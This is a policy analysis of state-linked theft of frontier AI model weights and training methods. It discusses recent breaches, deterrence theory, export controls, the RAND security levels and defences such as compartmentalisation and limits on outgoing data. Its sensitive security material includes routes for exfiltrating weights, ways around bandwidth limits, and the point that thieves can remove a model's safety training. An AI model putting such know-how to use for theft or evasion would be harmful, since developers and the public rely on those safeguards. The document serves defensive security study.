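# State-linked theft of AI model weights and training assets, and whether it can be deterred

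## AI assets worth stealing, and what it means to deter theft

A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, costs a great deal to build and very little to copy. Much of the building cost goes toward producing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Governments and companies close to them therefore have a reason to steal the weights if they want the capability without the expense.

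The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The report surveys the evidence, and its advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries.

A year later the finding needs a qualification, because outsiders have reached model weights of some kind. The public record in early December 2026 still seems to lack a confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state. Fireworks AI, a US company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In November it confirmed that the early-October breach had touched "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Taiwanese press report by 林 (2026), *警惕AI資安風險*,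 says the intruders gained access to incomplete model weights. The Russian business magazine Инк also lists weights among the material compromised in the breach of 24 October. Fireworks linked the early-October breach to a criminal group and named nobody for the later one. None of these accounts identifies the models. Since Fireworks gives developers access to open models, which anyone can download, they were more probably customised versions of published models than the weights of a frontier developer.

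US officials and companies have alleged large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The new model picks up some of the older one's abilities without its developer having to build them from scratch. The copier needs only the model's answers, not its weights, and distillation is unauthorised when the provider's terms forbid it. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six China-based AI firms of distilling American frontier models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has warned of "countermeasures" if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models.

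A Reuters article carried by its French service, Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, draws the same contrast between the many reported cases of distillation and the few known cases of stolen weights. It covers letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their weights. The companies and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately comment. Khanna's need to ask suggests that little of this information reaches the public. In December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI,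 Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If correct, the report is evidence that the companies are vulnerable, but not that anyone has exploited the vulnerability.

It is unclear how reassuring the absence of such a case should be. Fireworks' first notice, in early October, reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, and the company took a month to correct it. The intruders wanted money. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks linked the attack to a wave of schemes to hijack and resell access to AI models, which victims tend to notice because of enormous bills. An intelligence service that copied a file and left would give its victim much less to notice.

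### What there is to steal

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), attributes modern AI capabilities largely to computing power, data and algorithms. An intruder can copy data and algorithms over a network, but not the chips and buildings that provide computing power. The data and algorithms take very different physical forms.

A model's weights are billions of numbers stored in a file or set of files. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A developer can guard the weights on secured servers, but a thief who copies them gets a finished model that the developer can't supervise. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic could ban and report accounts that had used its Claude models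 in ways that might support biological weapons development, partly because those models run on a closed system that the company oversees. Someone who runs a model on private hardware escapes that oversight and can remove the safeguards. The article concerns models whose developers publish the weights, but the holder of a stolen closed model would be in the same position. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and wouldn't get the newer models the developer goes on to build.

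Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. A trend cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues shows their value. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind on methods would need about eight times the computing power for the same result, if none of the better methods had become public in the meantime. Insights are spread across code on researchers' machines, documents, messages and people's heads, and a conversation or a visible screen may be enough to give one away. Someone who has a model's weights can also work out some of the methods behind them.

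Most of the remaining assets are training data and code, which developers keep in large stores that many people, often including outside suppliers, need to access. In the Fireworks affair, for example, Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, had given Fireworks an access key to a store of shared data, and the key leaked. An attacker used it to copy records of sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. The store was read-only, which protects data against alteration but not copying. Chinese developers can get some training data without stealing it, because American data-labelling companies sell it to them. Two congressional committee chairmen criticised this trade in November, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

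### Who counts as state-linked

A state-linked actor is a person, group or company that acts on a government's orders, with its help, or with its knowledge and toleration. An intelligence officer may steal weights on orders, and a contractor may do the same for a fee. A criminal gang may steal for profit while the local police ignore it in return for a share of the proceeds. A private company may steal a competitor's data for purely commercial reasons while officials know about it and do nothing. Jason Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012), a paper for the Atlantic Council, divides state involvement into ten grades, from a state that forbids attacks from its territory and helps to stop them, to one that runs outside hackers and its own cyber forces as a single operation.

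The grade of state involvement matters because it determines whom a victim can respond to, and how. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), a private party's conduct counts as the state's own if the party acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Merely tolerating the conduct is generally not enough. If an intelligence service carried out a theft, the victim's government has a dispute with another government. If a company did it unprompted, it may be better to sanction the company and press its government to police it. Attribution therefore means establishing both who carried out an operation and who, if anyone, ordered it.

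The allegations against Chinese developers show how hard it is to grade state involvement. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China allege that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They also call the free distribution of Chinese models a deliberate strategy "backed by state policy and capital", and devote one annex to state support for developers and another to the developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force. Subsidies and military ties show that a company is close to the state, but not that anyone in government ordered a particular act of extraction or knew of it. Treating every such company as an arm of Beijing may also be self-defeating, because a government that will be blamed either way has less reason to restrain its companies.

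### Espionage and sabotage

Espionage is the secret collection of information that its owner wants to keep private. In computer networks it usually means exfiltration, or copying data out of a network without permission. If someone steals a model's weights this way, the owner still has them and they still work. Sabotage means damaging, slowing or secretly altering an AI system or the infrastructure it depends on, for instance by corrupting a model's training data or cutting the power to a data centre.

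The same intrusion can be used for both copying and tampering. At Cursor, some of the copied session records contained credentials, which gave the attacker further access. On 29 October the attacker planted a tampered copy of an Anthropic coding extension in Cursor's own marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and tried to install a backdoor on users' machines. A defender who had caught the intruder halfway could not have known whether the intrusion would end in copying or tampering. States have this problem with one another. *Beyond Denial* (Siebens and Pytlak, 2025), a paper from the Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington, observes that the capabilities governments build for intelligence and active defence are often indistinguishable from those that create and exploit weaknesses in other people's systems.

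Governments treat spying as a normal part of statecraft, though they also make it a crime at home. Siebens and Pytlak argue that governments hold back from severe penalties because they spy themselves and do not want the same treatment. Theft of frontier weights fits this arrangement badly because the method is ordinary espionage but the loss may be unusually large. Khanna wrote in his letters that a theft of advanced weights by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a click.

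### Four ways to discourage an attack

To deter someone is to persuade him not to act by making him expect that the costs will exceed the benefits. Reduced to its bare form, a thief goes ahead when

p × V > C + q × L

Here p is the chance that the theft succeeds, and V is what the asset is worth to the thief. C is what he spends on the operation, plus any harm it does to his own interests. The chance that the victim identifies him and responds is q, and L is the loss that the response would inflict. All of these are the thief's own estimates, so a defence he has not noticed may stop the theft but cannot deter him from attempting it.

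The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), described four mechanisms that can shift this balance: denial, punishment, entanglement and norms. He argued that Cold War images of nuclear retaliation are misleading because most hostile acts in cyberspace look more like crime, which governments discourage but never eliminate.

Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail or to yield little. A developer keeps its weights on isolated machines that only a handful of staff can reach, and a foreign service, having looked at the effort involved, spends its budget elsewhere. In the inequality, p falls and C rises. Denial works against a thief whose name nobody knows, which is its great practical merit. Siebens and Pytlak think policymakers oversell it all the same. Better defence remains essential in their view, but it has not produced much deterrence,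 and they want governments to say which acts they will punish and then to do so. (Microsoft supported their project.)

Punishment deters by raising q and L. The United States might, for example, indict the officers who ran a theft and sanction the company that received the weights. Private firms can help trace an intrusion, but only a government can indict or impose sanctions, so Siebens and Pytlak treat deterrence as a question of political resolve more than of technology. Punishment depends on attribution more than Nye's other mechanisms do. If the thief expects to stay anonymous, q is close to zero and the size of the threatened penalty hardly matters.

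Entanglement means that an attacker would also hurt itself. For example, the congressional inquiry into Chinese models found that Anysphere, the American company behind Cursor, built its flagship model on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. An American operation to corrupt Moonshot's models could therefore damage an American product. Entanglement restrains sabotage because sabotage breaks something that both sides use, but it does little to restrain theft, because quietly copying a rival's weights breaks nothing and adds little to C.

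Norms discourage an act by making it disreputable, so a government that breaks a promise not to steal risks its standing with others. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. US officials later accused China of breaking the agreement, which China denied. Because the agreement prohibits only knowing support, a government could ignore theft by a company without clearly violating it.

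Nye held that weak attribution does little to hinder deterrence by denial, entanglement or norms. This seems too optimistic about norms, because a state that nobody suspects loses no reputation, so the norm can then work only by influencing officials inside the government considering the theft. It is easier to accept his broader conclusion that whether deterrence works depends on who is being deterred from what. Another school of thought, which Siebens and Pytlak dispute, goes further and gives up on deterring everyday intrusions. Its best-known advocates, Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, describe cyberspace as a place of constant competition that states tacitly agree to keep short of armed conflict. The large number of intrusions supports their view, but only partly, because nobody can count the attacks that deterrence prevented.

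Any attempt to punish theft must account for escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, such as a move from spying to sabotage or from cyber to military means. States broadly agree that some cyber operations can amount to a use of force or an armed attack, which would allow a much harsher response. They have no agreed test for when that happens, and Siebens and Pytlak note that in practice the targeted state judges by the harm it believes it has suffered. Copying model weights destroys nothing and, on most interpretations, would fall well below that threshold, but a government convinced that it had just lost its lead in AI might judge the theft more severely.

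## How rising value changes the incentive to steal

The rule above, that theft is worthwhile when p × V > C + q × L, is this report's own simplification, not an established model from the literature. It also compares averages, so it fits an intelligence service that runs many operations better than an official who would lose his career over one.

If V, the asset's value to the thief, rises and nothing else changes, some operations that were not worthwhile become worthwhile. The thief also has reason to spend more on each attempt. If a model is worth $300 million to him, raising his chance of success by one percentage point is worth $3 million. If the model is worth $3 billion, the same increase is worth $30 million, which can justify hiring better people and trying for longer. A defence can therefore become inadequate without getting any weaker. In *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda based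 on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also expect theft and tampering to become more likely as AI systems become more valuable. Several of them work for companies that sell AI security, and they disclose that their recommendations could expand that market. Their inference is still sound if the penalty L stays the same, but a victim might punish the theft of a more valuable asset more harshly.

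### What a stolen model is worth

V is the difference between what the thief can do with the asset and what he could have done without it. He may be able to train his own model, download an open one or pay for access to a closed one. He may also turn to distillation, which spares the copier much of the computing and engineering cost, according to an article in Just Security. A model that was expensive to develop may therefore be worth little to a thief who has a good free alternative.

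The most obvious gain from stealing model weights is avoiding the cost of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but such figures depend heavily on what is counted. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, which it said excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Someone who steals finished weights skips both the final run and the failed experiments before it. The saving shrinks with time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) uses an estimate that better algorithms and cheaper hardware cut the cost of training a model of a given ability about fourfold each year. At that rate, weights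 that would save a thief $400 million today would save $100 million if stolen a year from now.

A government may care more about the months it gains on a rival than about the money. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be. Nobody had a clear answer, but she infers from American policy that the implicit one is "the larger, the better". If Washington values each month of its lead this much, Beijing may put a similar value on taking months away. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that stealing models could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry could not keep up. A single theft would do this only briefly, because the victim would keep improving its models, so a country relying on theft alone would have to steal repeatedly to stay level.

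The thief also escapes the developer's oversight and safeguards, which no ordinary customer can pay to do. Even if a developer has trained a model to refuse harmful requests, people who hold the weights can often reverse this training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute.

He can also study the model for weaknesses. With the weights on his own machines, he can test ways of misleading it as often as he likes without the developer seeing. If banks and ministries use the same model, what he learns may help him attack them. This part of V is hard to estimate. Unlike the other parts, it does not disappear when someone releases an equally capable open model, because it depends on which model the victims use. It lasts until they replace that model, or longer if its successor has the same faults.

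### Why a stolen method can outlast a stolen model

Anyone with a model's weights can see the size and arrangement of its layers. They can learn much less about how the developer cleaned the data or ordered the stages of training, so a thief who wants those methods needs documents, code or people.

Rapid progress in methods reduces the value of stolen weights and raises the value of stolen methods. If computing needs went on halving every eight months, as in the trend that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, others could reproduce a stolen model two years later with an eighth of the original computing power. A method doesn't lose value in the same way, because its owner can apply it to later models. A method that cuts the computing needed for training by a fifth saves 20 units on a run of 100. The computing that goes into frontier models has been growing roughly fivefold a year, and at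 that rate the same method would save 100 units on next year's run of 500.

The RAND team gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's judgments of a model's answers to improve it. Someone who stole this technique before its publication could have made every later language model he trained more useful, even though the theft would have given him no model to run. The team concludes that some methods are, in certain respects, more strategically valuable than any single model. This is a judgment, since the team did not try to quantify the damage from the theft of any particular method.

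A method also loses its value when a better one appears or others discover it independently, which the RAND team thinks can take anywhere from weeks to years. Turning a training method into a model also requires chips, data and engineers. A group without them might still find a method worth stealing, because it could sell it to a better-equipped group. Weights, by contrast, are immediately useful to anyone who can run the model.

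### How quickly open models catch up

An open-weight model removes most of the incentive to steal a closed model that is no better. The US Commerce Department relied on this argument in its January 2025 export controls on model weights, which the Trump administration abandoned that May. The rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the department's reasoning that nobody who threatened American security would have an "incentive to divert" weaker closed models. The department was right about the main effect but slightly overstated it, because a model that is weaker overall may still be better at one task, and a spy may want the weights of the model his target uses.

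Estimates differ on how long a thief would have before open models catch up with a stolen one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. It likened the average gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so four months looks like the short end of the range. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones.

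The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in May that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public.

AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives six to seven months as of October 2026. The gap in particular skills can differ widely from these averages. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The strongest closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing,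 in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, did so in none. Kimi K3 did better on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finishing the attack in one of ten attempts.

An intelligence service that wants a model for hacking may therefore have to wait much longer for an equally capable open model than a company that wants one for writing reports. V for the same model could be falling towards zero for the company while it is still high for the service.

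### A thief still needs chips

A thief has to run stolen weights to use them, and running a large model for many people takes a lot of hardware. Ord observes that the thief has to pay for this. If the stolen model were used as widely as the leading companies' models and needed a lot of computing for each answer, running it could cost the thief far more than the theft saved in training.

Ord's rule of thumb for models that improve when they compute for longer before answering is that using ten times as much computing on an answer improves performance about as much as using five times (10^0.7) as much in training. If a developer uses 100 times the basic amount of computing on each hard task and a thief can afford only the basic amount, the thief gets roughly the performance of a model trained with one twenty-fifth of the computing, since 100^0.7 is about 25. Ord warns against relying too heavily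 on such formulas, because extra computing helps much more with some tasks than with others. He also suggested that the value of stolen weights might stop growing, but only if training runs stayed at about the size of the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Epoch AI's speculative estimates give GPT-5 about three times as much training computing as GPT-4, and xAI's Grok 4 more than twenty times as much, so at least one developer has gone well beyond that size.

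A shortage of chips matters far less to a thief with a narrow purpose, such as hacking, than to one who wants to serve a hundred million customers or run thousands of copies to do research. According to AISI, one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 at list prices with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A thousand attempts would cost $85,000. A thief running the weights himself would face different costs, but any serious intelligence service could afford them.

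Chinese buyers have also found ways around the American controls on advanced chips. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper proposing a system for tracking chips, describes the October 2026 arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers with Nvidia chips went to China through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China also buys large volumes of advanced chips lawfully and avoids the controls by renting chips through the cloud. Rented chips are less attractive to a thief than to an ordinary developer, because the thief would have to put the stolen weights on someone else's machines.

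### How delay can reverse the choice

Because open models catch up, the thief has a limited time in which to profit, and he loses part of it getting the model to work. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Each month that he can use the stolen model before an equally capable open model is released is worth $100 million to him, and that release comes four months after the theft. His chance of success is one in five (p = 0.2), and the operation costs $20 million (C). There is a 30 per cent chance that the victim identifies and punishes him (q = 0.3), which would cost him $50 million (L).

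The right-hand side of the rule is then $20 million + 0.3 × $50 million = $35 million, however long the thief takes. The left-hand side depends on how many months of exclusivity remain once the model is working.

| Months needed to put the model to use | Exclusive months left | V | p × V | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $300m | $60m | gain of $25m |
| 2 | 2 | $200m | $40m | gain of $5m |
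| 3 | 1 | $100m | $20m | loss of $15m |

Two more months of delay turn a profitable theft into a losing one, even though the thief is just as likely to succeed and faces the same punishment. He breaks even at two and a quarter months. If he needed only one month, the victim would have to raise the chance of punishment from 30 to 80 per cent, or the penalty from $50 million to about $133 million, just to reduce his average gain to zero. Delay, like other forms of denial, also works against a thief nobody has identified.

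Some of the delay comes from hardware. A model built to run efficiently on one company's chips needs new software before it runs well on another's. DeepSeek is now doing this work to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Defenders can also gain time by delaying the theft itself. If intruders get in two months after a model's release, they have two months less to use it before an open model matches it. If they steal it before release, they also gain the months the developer spends testing it.

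The result is sensitive to how far open models lag behind. With an eight-month lag, like the one CAISI measured, a thief who needed three months would still have five left and would gain $65 million on average. The example also assumes that the stolen model is worth nothing once an equally good open model exists. If the methods he could learn from the weights were worth another $75 million to him, a three-month delay would only make him break even.

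Delay becomes a weaker defence as a model's value rises. With these costs and chances, V must exceed $175 million for the theft to pay, so at $100 million a month the thief needs 1.75 exclusive months. If the value rises to $1 billion a month, he needs about five days. A three-month delay would then still leave him with an average gain of $165 million, and to make the theft unprofitable the defender would have to delay him until about five days before the open model appeared. Delay is therefore most useful for protecting moderately valuable models. For the most valuable ones, the defender has to rely more on p, q and L.

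### Do chip controls encourage theft?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A country that can't buy enough chips to train its own frontier models may be more inclined to steal someone else's, but the same shortage makes a stolen model harder to use.

The controls both strengthen and weaken the incentive to steal. They make training more expensive, so a theft saves more money. They also slow Chinese developers, which makes each month of lead harder to gain honestly. The open models that test best, such as Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, come from Chinese companies, so slowing those companies also delays the release of an open model as good as the stolen one, which would make the stolen weights worthless. But the controls also make the thief take longer to put the model to use and pay more to run it.

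In the example, suppose the controls delay an equally capable open model from four months to six, and the thief needs three months instead of one to get the stolen model running. He still has three exclusive months, so his incentive is unchanged. But if he needs only a few servers and can get them from a smuggler, he is still ready after one month. He then has five exclusive months and gains $65 million on average instead of $25 million. Controls that hold back large training projects but let small shipments through may therefore create the strongest incentive to steal.

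This second case seems more realistic for an intelligence service. As Ord points out, training works best with a large number of chips in one data centre, whereas developers can spread the work of running a model over many places. A chip shortage therefore probably hinders training more than modest use. For a company that wants to sell a stolen model's services to millions of people, a shortage could make theft either more or less attractive. The same applies to stolen methods, which are especially useful to a developer who needs to get more out of scarce chips but almost useless to one with hardly any.

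Direct evidence would be a count of attempted thefts before and after the controls, but no such count is public. Khanna has written to the AI companies asking for information that could help supply one. Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the first controls took effect. Any rise in theft since then could be due to the controls or to AI models having become much more valuable.

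Indirect evidence on whether the controls widen China's lag is mixed. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the lag might grow to nine months, up from the three to six that Mozilla had estimated in September. It cited tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had postponed releases for lack of chips, but also stronger defences against distillation. Weeks earlier, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence had found the American lead at a record low of 3 per cent and questioned whether it would last, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That figure comes from one benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. A two-point gap can't be converted into months, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

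Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined chips as a permanent chokepoint. If so, the controls probably encourage theft less than the simple argument implies, because they hold Chinese developers back less.

The claim is plausible for a spy service with a narrow use in mind, but unproven beyond that. Anyone behind the frontier would have a motive to steal even without export controls, since stolen weights would still save money and time. Lifting the controls to discourage theft would also be risky, because a thief who stole a model anyway could then buy the chips to run it on a large scale.

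## How weights and methods are stolen and protected

In the rule p × V > C + q × L, the thief's chance of success, p, depends on who the thief is and what defenses he faces. A server that keeps out a lone amateur may be quickly breached by an intelligence service. A company that calls its security strong therefore tells outsiders little unless it also names the attacker it has in mind. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) set out a common scale for rating security by the attacker it can stop, and people in the industry are referring to that scale when they use terms like "SL3" or "SL4".

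### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of defence

The study covers only the theft or copying of frontier models' weights, not sabotage, training data or misuse through ordinary customer access. Weights are a natural focus for protection because they combine the results of expensive chips, data and methods in one object. They are also easier to guard than most secrets because the files are large and most people who use a model at work never need to read all of it. A developer can therefore require them to use an interface that returns the model's answers without giving access to its weights.

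RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories. Five are what most people would call hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, undermining the system that controls access, bypassing the security system altogether, and exploiting weaknesses specific to AI. The other four are access to internal data or networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribing, recruiting or deceiving staff.

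The team listed a route if it found a real attack that had used it, or if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely. For a few advanced methods, the team relied on several experts who vouched for unpublished cases. Most of the listed routes have therefore been used in real attacks, though usually not against AI companies.

The length of the list matters because a thief needs only one route. If a developer cut the thief's chance of success on each of the 38 routes to 2 per cent, and the routes were independent, the thief would still have a 54 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked (1 − 0.98^38). Real routes overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a developer that spends its whole budget on the few most obvious routes will get less protection than it expects.

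RAND sorts attackers into levels by the effort behind a particular operation, so the same intelligence service can appear at different levels depending on how badly it wants the target.

| Operational capacity | Typical attacker | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
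| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state cyber unit on a standard operation | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| OC5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is a set of measures that would probably stop an attacker in the category with the same number, from OC1 to OC5. A company at SL3 should withstand a criminal gang, but probably not a determined foreign intelligence service. The levels are points on a continuum, and they are far apart, since an OC5 operation can cost 100 times as much as an OC4 one. The $20 million operation in the invented example above would fall between OC4 and OC5.

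The security level a company needs therefore depends on the value of its model. A government has no reason to mount an OC5 operation for weights worth $50 million to it, but it may for weights worth $10 billion, in which case SL4 is no longer enough to keep the company safe. The scale also rates attackers by their people and money, and AI may make these a poor guide to what an attacker can do. AISI's simulated network attack, which cost $85 an attempt, suggests that a small group with a capable model could do some of the work of a larger group.

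### Where the estimates came from

RAND had no record of attempted weight thefts from which to calculate success rates, so it interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four more were independent experts who had worked at such companies. Six came from national security agencies, six from the security industry, and only two were specialists in insider threats.

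The experts first estimated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. The team then showed them its tentative scores, invited corrections, and held workshops where the experts could debate the scores. The published figures are rounded averages.

This is a reasonable way to pool knowledge that nobody can publish, but the scores are less certain than they look in a table. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the team encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong, so silence counted more or less as agreement. People who see a tentative score before giving their own also tend to stay near it. If half the experts think an attack is easy and half think it is nearly impossible, the average describes nobody's view. The scores are most useful for ranking, because judging that an intelligence service would find a route easier than a criminal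 gang would takes much less knowledge than estimating how often either would succeed.

### Protecting what people know

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights. They kept the five classes of attacker, listed 44 attack vectors and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. These apply in addition to the levels for weights, since stolen weights reveal some of the methods. A company can choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thinks thieves mainly want the weights.

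The main change is that people matter more. The experts in this study rated human intelligence, and weaknesses in the defender's staffing and procedures, as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5. This weakens the scale's basic idea that better defences stop all but the more capable attackers. An amateur lacks the skill and money to break into an isolated network, but can still listen to a researcher who says too much at a conference dinner, perhaps without realising that he has revealed anything.

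The RAND team mainly recommends compartmentalisation, dividing information, staff and systems so that few people know a whole method and few machines hold a full description of it. The divisions become stricter from ISL2 to ISL5. If 200 people know a method and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. The 1 per cent is an assumption, but at any low rate of leaking, cutting the number of people who know a method greatly reduces the chance of a leak.

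In the summer of 2024, OpenAI began restricting staff access through what it called "information tents", according to Babel's Ukrainian summary of a 2025 *Financial Times* report. Employees working on the model later released as o1, codenamed Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was inside the Strawberry tent before discussing it in a shared office. Sources at the company told the newspaper that the policy had greatly reduced the number of people with access to new algorithms.

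The tents can also slow research, because a researcher outside the tent can't spot a mistake in the method or suggest a better one, and two teams may solve the same problem without knowing it. Compartments also protect a method less as it succeeds, because a company that wants to use it in every new model has to teach it to more people.

### What a limit on outgoing data can do

Because weights are large files, their owner can slow a theft by limiting connection speed, an advantage that the owner of a method doesn't have. Copying a terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), but about 93 days if the developer limits the connection to 1 Mbit/s.

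| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| A collection of code | 1 gigabyte | 80 seconds | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| A 20-page account of a method | 100 kilobytes | under a hundredth of a second | under a second |

The slower copy gives the defender more time to notice the theft. If the developer's monitoring has a 2 per cent chance of catching the transfer on any given day, a thief who needs 22 hours will succeed 98 times in 100, while one who needs 93 days will succeed only about 15 times in 100. The delay also uses up the time in which the stolen model is valuable. In the earlier example, a three-month delay was enough to turn an average gain into a loss. A limit of 1 Mbit/s would impose that delay even if nobody detected the thief.

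A limit on each machine is not enough, however. A server that sends its users 1,000 words a second, at six bytes a word, sends about 48,000 bits a second, so a limit of 1 Mbit/s would not slow it. But a thousand such servers, each sending at its limit, could together send 1,000 Mbit/s and leak a terabyte in a little over two hours. The developer has to limit the total. Even then, the ordinary answers of those thousand servers add up to a terabyte about every two days, so a busy company also has to control where its data goes.

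OpenAI has adopted a rule of this second kind. Babel reports that the company protects its weights by blocking outgoing internet connections unless they are specifically approved. The measures Anthropic introduced in May 2025 include limits on outgoing bandwidth and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions.

A thief can also compress the file, though the copied model will work slightly worse. Compressing it to a quarter of its size cuts a 93-day transfer to about 23 days. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, which is why RAND's list includes physical entry and disloyal staff.

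The last row of the table shows why a limit on outgoing data can't protect methods. A limit low enough to stop a 20-page document would also stop staff from sending email. Even if the limit worked perfectly, a researcher could remember the main idea and explain it to someone in person, so the developer has to control who learns the idea.

In December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that leading AI companies had made discoveries, which it did not describe, that threatened widely used encryption. An adversary that stole them or found them independently could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. A joint statement by the agency and other US officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread, Daily Sabah reported. These discoveries are results that AI systems helped to find, not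 training methods, but they pose the same problem for defenders because a valuable mathematical result may be only a few pages long.

### Where the companies stand

The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter when it reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or slightly below. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, which could not verify the report. Articles in other newspapers, such as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026), are based on the same story and do not independently confirm it.

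The newspaper quoted one critic by name, Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at both OpenAI and Anthropic. She said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against China, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic said it had invested significantly in securing its weights and stressed that governments and companies needed to keep cooperating. It neither accepted nor disputed the rating in the reply the Free Press Journal reports.

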